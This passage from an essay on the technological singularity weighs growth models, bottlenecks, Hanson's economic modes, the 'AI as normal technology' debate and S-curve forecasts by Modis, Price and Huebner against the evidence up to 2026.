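Benford thought a simple "resistive term" was enough to keep any singularity finite, and he counted both breakdowns and the anger of the people left behind as resistance. He thought most of humanity would take no part, and that a small group that raced ahead would still depend on everyone else for physical necessities.

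Whether resistance prevents infinite growth depends on how the resistance grows with x. Subtracting resistance in proportion to x from hyperbolic growth gives dx/dt = kx² − cx. If x starts at 1, k is 0.1 and c is 0.05, growth starts at half the rate it would have without resistance, but x still becomes infinite, after 13.9 years instead of ten. To prevent that from any starting level, the resistance has to grow faster than the x² term. A term proportional to x³ does this and produces the mixed curve, with its explosive middle and its ceiling. Benford was right that some resistive term can always prevent infinite growth, but a simple one may only delay it.

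Vinge suspected that some barriers people regard as immutable are misconceptions. He also expected superhuman beings to soon have their own infrastructure and so depend little on those who stayed behind. If he was right, resistance from the rest of society would matter less and less, although the first machine-run factories would still need sites, permits and human suppliers.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

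Suppose people spend half of a ten-year project thinking and the other half waiting for experiments, permits and deliveries. Even if machines did the thinking instantly, the project would still take five years, so it would go only twice as fast.

More generally, if a fraction b of a project's time cannot be shortened and the rest, which is thinking, goes s times as fast, the project goes 1/(b + (1 − b)/s) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

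| Share of time that cannot be shortened | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 19.6 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5.0 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

The same arithmetic applies to Yudkowsky's argument, in which computer speed becomes infinite after four years. Suppose that one of the two years needed for the first doubling of speed goes on experiments, and that the experiments for each later doubling also take a year. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, and none takes less than a year. Ten doublings take 12 years, compared with 4 in the original argument and 20 for unaided people. Speed never becomes infinite but grows exponentially, doubling every year or so.

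Unlike a ceiling, a bottleneck of this kind slows change without ending it. With year-long experiments, computers in this example still become a thousand times as fast in 12 years and a million times as fast in 22. A ceiling at 100 times the starting speed would prevent any further gain, even if every experiment were instantaneous.

Bottlenecks can also shrink. If each round of experiments took 10% less time than the last, the experiments would add up to ten years and the thinking to two, and computer speed would again become infinite, after 12 years. This makes More's exception for nanotechnology and robotics a large one, because machines that could build and test things faster with every generation would remove much of the delay he expected.

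### Hanson's two modes of growth

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what would make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power. He answered with a model of the supply of and demand for capital, where capital meant anything that helps make what people want, including skills.

The demand comes from the investment projects that technology makes possible. If investors undertake the best projects first, the worst one they still find worthwhile sets the market rate of return. The supply comes from savers, who want compensation for waiting. Hanson thought evolution had set their impatience at about 3% a year, which halves the value of a future good for every 23 years of delay. He reasoned that a child, one generation later, shares half of its parent's genes. Savers also want an extra percentage point of return for each percentage point of growth in consumption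 per person, because people who expect to be richer later value extra income less.

Let p be the 3% discount rate, g the growth of consumption per person and n the growth of population. The market return is then p + g. If people use a share s of their capital to make more capital, and investors keep a share i of what it earns, total growth is s/i times the market return. Writing x for s/i gives g + n = x(p + g), or

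g + n = x(p − n)/(1 − x)

In 1995 population was growing by 1.4% a year and Hanson's estimate of x was 68%, which gives total growth of 3.4% a year. With the same population growth, the economy would grow by 14% a year at x = 90%, by 30% at 95% and by 158% at 99%.

These figures show his two modes. In the slow mode, better technology mostly leads people to save more, and human impatience holds down the rate of return. In the fast mode, saving is close to its limit, so better technology raises the rate of return instead, and growth can become extremely fast.

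Hanson doubted that a single invention could move the economy from one mode to the other. Investors who foresee a very profitable project race to be first, starting as soon as it promises an ordinary return, and most of the extra profit disappears in the race. His example was the contest among software companies to own the dominant operating system for personal computers, which Microsoft won. To raise growth, a technology has to improve even the worst project anyone undertakes, so it has to help almost everywhere. Making electricity free to generate would not be enough, since consumers pay mostly for its transport. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he made the same point about complex machines, in which even a spectacular improvement to one part usually improves the whole only a little.

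The gradual accumulation of all technologies might still bring about a transition. Hanson estimated that x was 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. From 1825 onwards it rose by about two percentage points a decade, a pace that would bring it to 100% around 2155. He therefore put a possible transition about a century and a half away.

That date is the least reliable part of the essay. Hanson calculated saving from growth rates, using x = (g + n)/(p + g), rather than measuring it directly. He admitted that his figure for growth per person in 1750, which came from two countries, was very crude. Population growth has since fallen to about 0.9% a year. If income per person is still growing by about 2%, his formula now gives an x of 58%, which is lower than in 1995, although he projected that it would rise to 100%.

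The requirement that a technology help almost everywhere has held up better, and AI is unusually well suited to meet it. Labour goes into nearly every project, so machines that could replace most labour would improve nearly every project, including the worst. Hanson himself expected at the symposium that growth would come in spurts once people could copy minds into computers, because the supply of human skill would no longer depend on how fast people have children.

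Hanson soon became bolder about timing. On 11 September 1998, during the open discussion of Vinge's ideas, he finished the first version of a paper describing economic history as a sequence of exponential modes: hunting, farming and industry. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) told the list that the paper basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century. Econlib (2008) quotes his later estimate that a transition like the last two would speed up growth 60- to 250-fold, so that a world economy doubling every 15 years would double in a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Either range would fit most people's idea of a singularity, though Hanson was extrapolating from only two earlier transitions.

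### The spread of a technology and its improvement

Sandberg told the symposium that the number of people who use a technology usually follows an S-curve. A few enthusiasts and rich people try it, then use grows rapidly, and growth stops when most people have it. In the 1980s Swedes nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" because hardly anyone else owned one. By 1998 a sizeable share of the population did. Sandberg thought technologies were spreading faster and faster, which would make it harder for a small group to leave everyone else behind. Such a group would also lack the specialists it needed. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely would be somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size.

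The ceiling on this kind of curve is the number of possible users, which doesn't indicate how good the technology can become. Phones kept improving long after nearly every Swede had one. Use can also keep growing after performance levels off. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, but in total they carry more than ten times as many passengers as in 1970.

People in the debate often failed to distinguish between how much of a technology gets built and how well it performs. Carl Feynman cast doubt on Moore's law, which is about how good chips are, by pointing out that the amount of canals, railways and paved roads Americans had built levelled off. A country stops building canals when it has enough of them or when railways are better. Neither reason implies that engineers will stop finding ways to shrink transistors. His comparison is more relevant to investment in chip factories,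 which need growing sales and therefore new users.

Vinge expected adoption to become much less of an obstacle. In the past, owners of expensive old equipment had been reluctant to scrap it. He thought new technologies would be so much better, and so easy to install, that competition would force people to adopt them anyway.

Finney was less sure. In the discussion that Finney and colleagues preserved, he imagined ideas leaving laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, and a "social shear" between people who pushed ahead and people who held back. Hanson replied that growth had long been like this, since there had always been more ideas than people could carry out. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index report* for 2026, governance, education and evaluation methods are lagging behind AI, which is consistent with both Finney's description and Hanson's.

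### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the modern version of More's case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that many speed limits delay the economic effects of a new AI capability. Developers have to build products, organisations have to change how they work, and both have to deal with regulation. In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes between methods (such as language models), products (such as a code editor with AI), early adoption, and the later adaptation of people and organisations.

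Their argument does not depend on a limit to what AI can do. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, maintains that the chain from capability to impact would stay long even if AI systems improved themselves. It also warns that people who adopted the normal-technology view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had accepted the mounting evidence that AI agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

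Early figures on use support them. According to Narayanan, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These ranges imply a 25% gain for each assisted hour. Counting users can mislead about how far adoption has progressed, because use measured in hours was still near the start of its curve.

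These numbers describe 2024, before agents could complete long tasks alone. National statistics still showed little change by May 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson found average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Vinge had named lasting technological unemployment as a symptom of an approaching singularity, and these figures showed little sign of it. But More's example of the computer suggests that such statistics can lag a technology by decades, so they are better evidence of how fast change is happening than of how large it will eventually be.

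If AI assisted half of all working hours with the same 25% gain, output per hour would rise by 12.5%, or about 1.2% a year over a decade. If AI did half of all work by itself at no cost, and people moved to the other half, output would double, which is 7% a year over a decade. In 2021, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year. Ten years of growth at 30% would multiply output almost 14-fold, so AI would have to take over about 93% of all work, including physical work. These calculations assume that the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. If people could switch to whatever machines produce cheaply, a smaller share would be enough.

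Critics object more to the word "normal" than to the claim that AI will spread slowly. *AI is not normal technology* grants that diffusion is slow, particularly where safety is at stake, but says AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* questions whether the label suits a future in which AI gradually replaces people in much of their work over a few decades. When machines took over physical work, people could move to mental work, but it is unclear what they would do if AI took over that too. The objection is fair, because More also expected a slow transition and thought it would carry humanity into a posthuman era.

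Thompson accepts the argument about jobs but not the idea that society can treat the risks as normal. Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this objection, since an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They answer that defenders can use AI too, and that governments should invest in making society more resilient.

AI companies are another exception to these delays. They can use a new model in their own research before releasing it, with no customers to persuade and few old habits to change. AI research could speed up for years before the rest of the economy does, so average economic growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories.

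## S-curves fitted to the history of science and change

Some critics have fitted S-curves to counts of scientists, inventions or turning points in history, and argued that progress as a whole has already passed its inflexion point. If they are right, the singularity that some Extropians were waiting for, the moment of fastest technological development, has already happened.

### Price and Horgan on the limits of science

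The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made an early version of this argument in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He found that science had grown exponentially since the seventeenth century, whether he counted scientists, journals or papers. Price (1965) put the total growth at a little under a millionfold in nearly 300 years, or a doubling about every 15 years.

The number of scientists could not keep growing this way, because it would eventually exceed the population. Derek J. de Solla Price calculated that another hundredfold rise would give "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog", in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*. Science had been growing tenfold every half century, so he put this "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. A review in The New York Review of Books noted that scientific workers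 already made up about 2% of the labour force. Their number could therefore rise at most fiftyfold before they made up all of it, which would take 85 years at the same rate.

Price suspected that the curve was already bending. *Science's Go-Go Growth*, in The Scientist, quotes his suggestion that the previous 250 years had been "a sort of adolescent stage". He had good reason to look for a bend, because an exponential looks the same at every date. Steady growth therefore could not explain why the science of his time, with its large teams and budgets, seemed so different from earlier science.

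He was right about the share of resources. The United States still spends only about 3.5% of its income on research, compared with a little under 3% in the mid-1960s. But Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, in an article excerpted by Digital Scholarship, found that the number of scientific publications was still growing exponentially. More countries had begun doing research, so the limit on the share of income any one country spends on it had not yet stopped total publications from growing.

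Price's limit applies only to human scientists, since having two scientists for every person is absurd unless some of the scientists are computer programs. His argument is therefore good evidence that human science cannot keep accelerating, but almost no evidence against Vinge, who expected machines to take over the work.

The science journalist John Horgan was gloomier, arguing in *The End of Science* (1996) that science's past success had left it less to discover. Nobody can discover evolution, relativity, quantum mechanics or the structure of DNA a second time, and he doubted that anything as important remained. He expected scientists to fill in details, develop applications, or practise what he called "ironic science", speculation about questions that no experiment can settle. Horgan drew on Gunther Stent, whose idea of a golden age Vinge had also cited.

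In 2002 Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for string theory or any other unified theory of physics by 2020, and Horgan won. The detection of the Higgs boson in 2012 and of gravitational waves in 2015 also fits his view, because theorists had predicted both decades earlier. The 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is speeding up fits his view less well, because hardly anyone had expected it.

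Horgan predicted a limit to fundamental discoveries but expected applied science to continue. Even if he is right, that limit may not prevent a superhuman machine, because building one may not require discovering any new law of nature.

### Modis's curve of change

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Theodore Modis, a professional forecaster who fitted logistic curves, tried to measure change across the history of the universe. He collected 302 turning points from thirteen lists, whose sources included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer and Modis himself. He grouped the events into 28 "canonical" milestones, starting with the Big Bang and ending with the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995.

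He defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. The change a milestone brings is therefore 1 divided by the number of years until the next. For example, the Renaissance comes 316 years before the Industrial Revolution on his list, so it scores 1/316, or 0.003. Nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor form one milestone, dated 1950. The next milestone, the Internet, comes 45 years later, so they score 1/45, or 0.022, which is seven times as much change as the Renaissance brought.

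Modis fitted two curves to these scores, with milestone number instead of date on the horizontal axis. One was an exponential, in which each milestone brings 2.13 times as much change as the one before. The other, the bell-shaped curve that describes the slope of a logistic, fitted somewhat better (a confidence level of 70% against 30%) and peaked at milestone 27.89, or about 1990. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) lists the dates that each fit implied for the next five milestones.

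| Milestone | Bell-shaped fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Milestones on the bell-shaped curve are always at least about 38 years apart. On the exponential, each gap is less than half as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time. Modis thought common sense ruled this out, because it would mean that people born in the 1940s would live to see all the change that can ever happen.

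But Modis's "exponential" is a function of the milestone's number. Plotted against time, it is a hyperbola, because the gaps between milestones shrink in proportion to the time left before the curve reaches infinity. Modis was therefore comparing an S-curve with runaway growth, and steady exponential progress could continue even if the runaway forecast fails. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) explicitly fits a hyperbola, with a singularity in about 2027. Korotayev's earlier *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* interpreted such a date as an inflexion point after which change would slow.

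Because his bell-shaped curve is symmetrical, Modis concluded that the universe is about halfway through its life and will end in roughly another 15 billion years. It is hard to believe that the dates of milestones such as the Internet, to which he fitted the curve, can be used to predict when the universe will end.

### How the choice of milestones affects the result

The case for the bell-shaped curve depends heavily on one gap between milestones. Modis's list has 45 years between the milestone of 1950 and the next one, compared with 42 in the bell-shaped fit and 29 in the exponential fit. The two curves are almost identical for nearly all earlier milestones. Apart from Sagan's, only Modis's own list covered the twentieth century. Several recent milestones had only one entry, so he could not calculate their uncertainty and assigned them the average instead.

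The exponential fit places milestones in 1979 and 1992. The second is close to Modis's date for the Internet, and the first could be filled by adding a milestone for the microprocessor, the personal computer and genetic engineering. Adding it removes the evidence for a slowdown, but it also moves the date of infinite change earlier, to about 2004, so the exponential fits the past better but fails even sooner as a forecast. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise notes that the data fit either the first half of a logistic or a run-up to a singularity.

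People also remember recent events better than distant ones. Modis raised this problem himself in 2012, after someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether people in a thousand years would have heard of either, and whether the acceleration might be an illusion.

The way people remember events could by itself produce almost all the acceleration Modis found. This assumes that people remember equally many events for every tenfold step back in time. If 28 milestones are spaced evenly on this scale from 15.5 billion years ago to five years ago, each is 2.25 times as recent as the one before. Modis's exponential fit gives a factor of 2.13. His method may add to the effect, because he sorted the events into time intervals that shrink geometrically towards the present.

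This is an even greater problem for Kurzweil, who used Modis's data in the milestone charts at the start of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to *The 21st Century Singularity*, he had published an early version in 2001. The charts plot the time until the next event against the time before the present, both on logarithmic scales, and the points lie close to a straight line. A list that follows human memory would produce the same line in any century, so a chart drawn in 1900 would have shown change accelerating towards 1900. Kurzweil claimed fifteen independent sources, but Modis (2006) pointed out in *The Singularity Myth* that one of them was the average of thirteen others.

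Years later, Modis answered his own objection that some milestones might have been forgotten. He thought people were unlikely to forget milestones of the highest importance, and noted that his forecasts depended mostly on the six since the Renaissance. His answer is reasonable for forgetting but doesn't address the opposite mistake of overrating what is new, which is most likely for those six.

Fitting an S-curve to change also assumes that change has a ceiling. Culpepper (2015), in *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, objected that the ceiling in population studies stands for resources such as food, and that ideas have no such limit. Modis has relied increasingly on an analogy with cream stirred into coffee, which he develops in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024). The cup is easy to describe before stirring and after complete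 mixing, and hardest to describe in between, when the cream forms swirls. He expects the complexity of human society to rise and fall in the same way. However, the analogy holds for closed systems, and the Earth receives a constant supply of energy from the sun. Even if society's complexity must eventually fall, the analogy doesn't indicate when.

### The argument from the "knee"

Modis's other argument against Kurzweil, which did not use milestones, was that every exponential in nature turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil agreed that limits exist but thought they were so far away that they hardly mattered, so Modis looked for a way to estimate how far away they were.

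He estimated how much growth remained from Kurzweil's claim that technology was approaching the "knee" of the curve, where growth begins to look explosive. In 2006 he looked at world population, American oil production and Moore's law, and found that the knee came at between 3% and 28% of the ceiling. That left room for at most about a thirtyfold increase, which he rounded up to a hundredfold. By 2011 he had narrowed the range to between sevenfold and tenfold by placing the knee between 10% and 13% of the ceiling. He chose 13% as the upper limit because the gap between the S-curve and its matching exponential is 15% at that point and becomes hard to overlook. He chose 10% as the lower limit because he believed that growth below this level cannot seriously affect society, just as a tree seedling can still be eaten by a rabbit.

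A seedling's growth is a poor analogy for technology. A computer's usefulness depends on its absolute power, not on what fraction that is of the power computers may someday reach. If engineers discovered that the limit was a thousand times higher than they had thought, today's computers would be just as useful.

The argument also depends on dating the knee correctly, but Modis had shown that an exponential has no knee. Stretching a graph's vertical axis moved the apparent knee from time 70 to time 7. He then placed the knee at the present for milestones and in 2045, the date of Kurzweil's singularity, for supercomputers.

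Neither date gives Modis the result he wanted for supercomputers. The fastest one in 2006 performed about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the knee came in 2006, even the generous hundredfold limit was far too low, because the fastest machine of November 2024 was about 6,000 times as powerful. If the knee comes in 2045, Modis's own estimate of the ceiling is just under 10²⁵ operations per second. That is far below the 10⁵⁰ Kurzweil had imagined, but it is about 500 million times Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain, so it would not prevent superhuman machines.

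With the knee at the present, the same rule put the peak of change in about 2020, with a new milestone every six months. Modis found this in "good agreement" with his bell-shaped fit, which peaked in about 1990 and never had milestones less than 38 years apart, but the two peak rates differ by a factor of about 75. If two inventions as important as the Internet appeared every year, people living at the time would surely think a singularity had arrived, even if the pace slowed afterwards.

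Several of his other ceilings were too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold. Intel's Poulson, his newest example, had 3.1 billion, and a single Nvidia chip had 80 billion by 2022, about 26 times as many. He expected Internet use outside Europe and the United States to level off for a time at 33% of the population, but by 2024 about two-thirds of all people were online. He also expected American output to grow by less each year from 2013 onwards, but since then it has grown by more dollars a year, after inflation, than it did in the 1990s.

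The ceiling of an S-curve fitted to world population depends heavily on the period chosen. Modis got a ceiling of about 9 billion people from twentieth-century data, but 1,750 billion from data going back to the time of Christ. He suggested that further S-curves might follow the present one. If so, we can infer little about the final limit from the present curve's ceiling.

The book containing Modis's chapter also includes replies from Kurzweil and Vinge. Modis, Kurzweil complained, had attacked a claim Kurzweil had never made. Kurzweil said his law concerned only information technology, so deaths from car accidents and AIDS were irrelevant. He also cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this roughly 43-million-fold speedup, and better algorithms contributed a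 factor of about 43,000.

Kurzweil was right that most of Modis's examples had nothing to do with Kurzweil's law. But he did not defend the milestone charts, which cover much more than information technology. Modis had also argued that a series of S-curves fits inside a larger S-curve, which levels off too. Kurzweil accepted a final limit but put it trillions of times above the level at the time, so the two disagreed about where that limit was.

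Vinge asked the better question of what level of computing and software is enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. A curve of milestones can't be used to answer this, because its vertical axis doesn't measure computing or software.

### Huebner's count of innovations

In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, put the peak much earlier, in 1873. He took more than 7,000 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each decade by the world's population. By 2005 the rate per person had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, roughly the same as in 1600, and he expected it to reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. He thought technology was about 85% of the way to a limit, which might be economic or might lie in the human brain.

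Dividing by population hides the growth in total innovation. A rate of seven innovations per billion people per year means about 4 a year in 1600, when the world had some 550 million people, and about 45 a year in 2005. The total had therefore risen more than tenfold while the rate per person was unchanged. The total matters more for a singularity, since one person's invention is available to everyone. Huebner's result is better evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, as Bloom and his colleagues later found with better data.

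John Smart, who headed the Acceleration Studies Foundation, replied in the same journal that innovation was still accelerating. He argued that much of it now happens inside machines and software, where historians don't notice it. This is plausible for fields like chip design, which involves thousands of small improvements that no general history would list. His examples of the virtual world Second Life and the dating service eHarmony were less convincing, since few people would consider either as important as the electric light.

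Historians may also need decades to recognise important innovations, which would make recent innovation look scarcer than it was. Modis's lists may have the opposite bias, making recent events look more important than they were. Correcting for these biases would require measuring them, which nobody has done.

Huebner's second source was American patents per person, which he found had peaked in 1915. The patent office granted about 430 patents per million Americans that year. In 2019 it granted about 510 per million to American residents alone. The decline he had fitted did not continue, though this doesn't show that people have become more inventive, because companies now patent more trivial inventions.

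Modis had tried his method on Richard Coren's list of 13 events and found a peak in about 1860. He called the agreement with 1990 exceptionally good for such a short list, but admitted that it must be partly luck. The three estimates of when progress was fastest, including Huebner's 1873, span about 130 years.

### The forecasts up to late 2026

Modis wrote in 2012 that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. His list has three for that century: modern physics, nuclear energy with DNA and the transistor, and the Internet. The pattern therefore implied at least four such milestones in 2025. It should have reached infinity even earlier, in about 2021, according to the dates in his table. The year 2025 comes from counting the same intervals from 2000 instead of 1995.

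The exponential forecast failed. Modis (2020) observed in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the milestones the exponential implied for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not appeared. A defender of the forecast could propose smartphones for the first and deep learning or gene editing for the second, but the forecast also implied milestones as important as the Internet every few days, and these have not occurred.

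The bell-shaped curve did better, though not as well as Modis believes. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, ten years earlier than he had forecast. He used only 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, and took 25 of the underlying events from a list that ChatGPT produced and he checked. The table gives the gaps between the most recent milestones and the next ones he expects.

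| Milestone | Year | Years until the next |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance | 1458 | 311 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1769 | 127 |
| Modern physics | 1896 | 55 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1951 | 44 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 |
| AI | 2023 | 29 (forecast) |
| Next milestone | 2052 (forecast) | 40 (forecast) |

Modis's data show the acceleration of change weakening, but they don't show the rate of change declining. Every gap that has ended is shorter than the one before, and only the forecast gaps get longer. The gaps used to shrink by more than half each time and have recently shrunk by 20% to 36%.

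They also contradict his original peak. The 28 years between the Internet and AI give the Internet a score of 0.036, about a third above the 2002 curve's maximum. By his own measure, change was faster after 1995 than at any earlier time, although he had said in 2002 that it was already slowing. The new fit moves the peak from about 1990 to about 2016. Each date is roughly ten years before he made the fit. Sandberg and his co-authors found the same kind of drift in other early fits.

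Modis's latest article, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), is more cautious and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse. He still expects AI to be the last steep part of the climb, followed in about 2050 by a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He supports this with a fit to population data, in which world population grew fastest in 1997, about 25 years before the peak of change. He suggests that children need about that long before they can contribute. As with Price's scientists, the link between population growth and change would weaken if machines did more of the inventing.

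*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) applies S-curves to AI alone. It dates the current wave's fastest development to about 2024 and projects that the wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 without a theoretical breakthrough. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024, which makes that peak look too early, although the two studies measure different things.

Modis's method cannot yet show whether change is declining, because it cannot score AI until the next milestone arrives. If that happens before 2051, the gap between the two milestones will be shorter than 28 years and AI's score will be another record. Superhuman machines would certainly qualify as a milestone, so their arrival before 2051 would refute the decline he forecasts.
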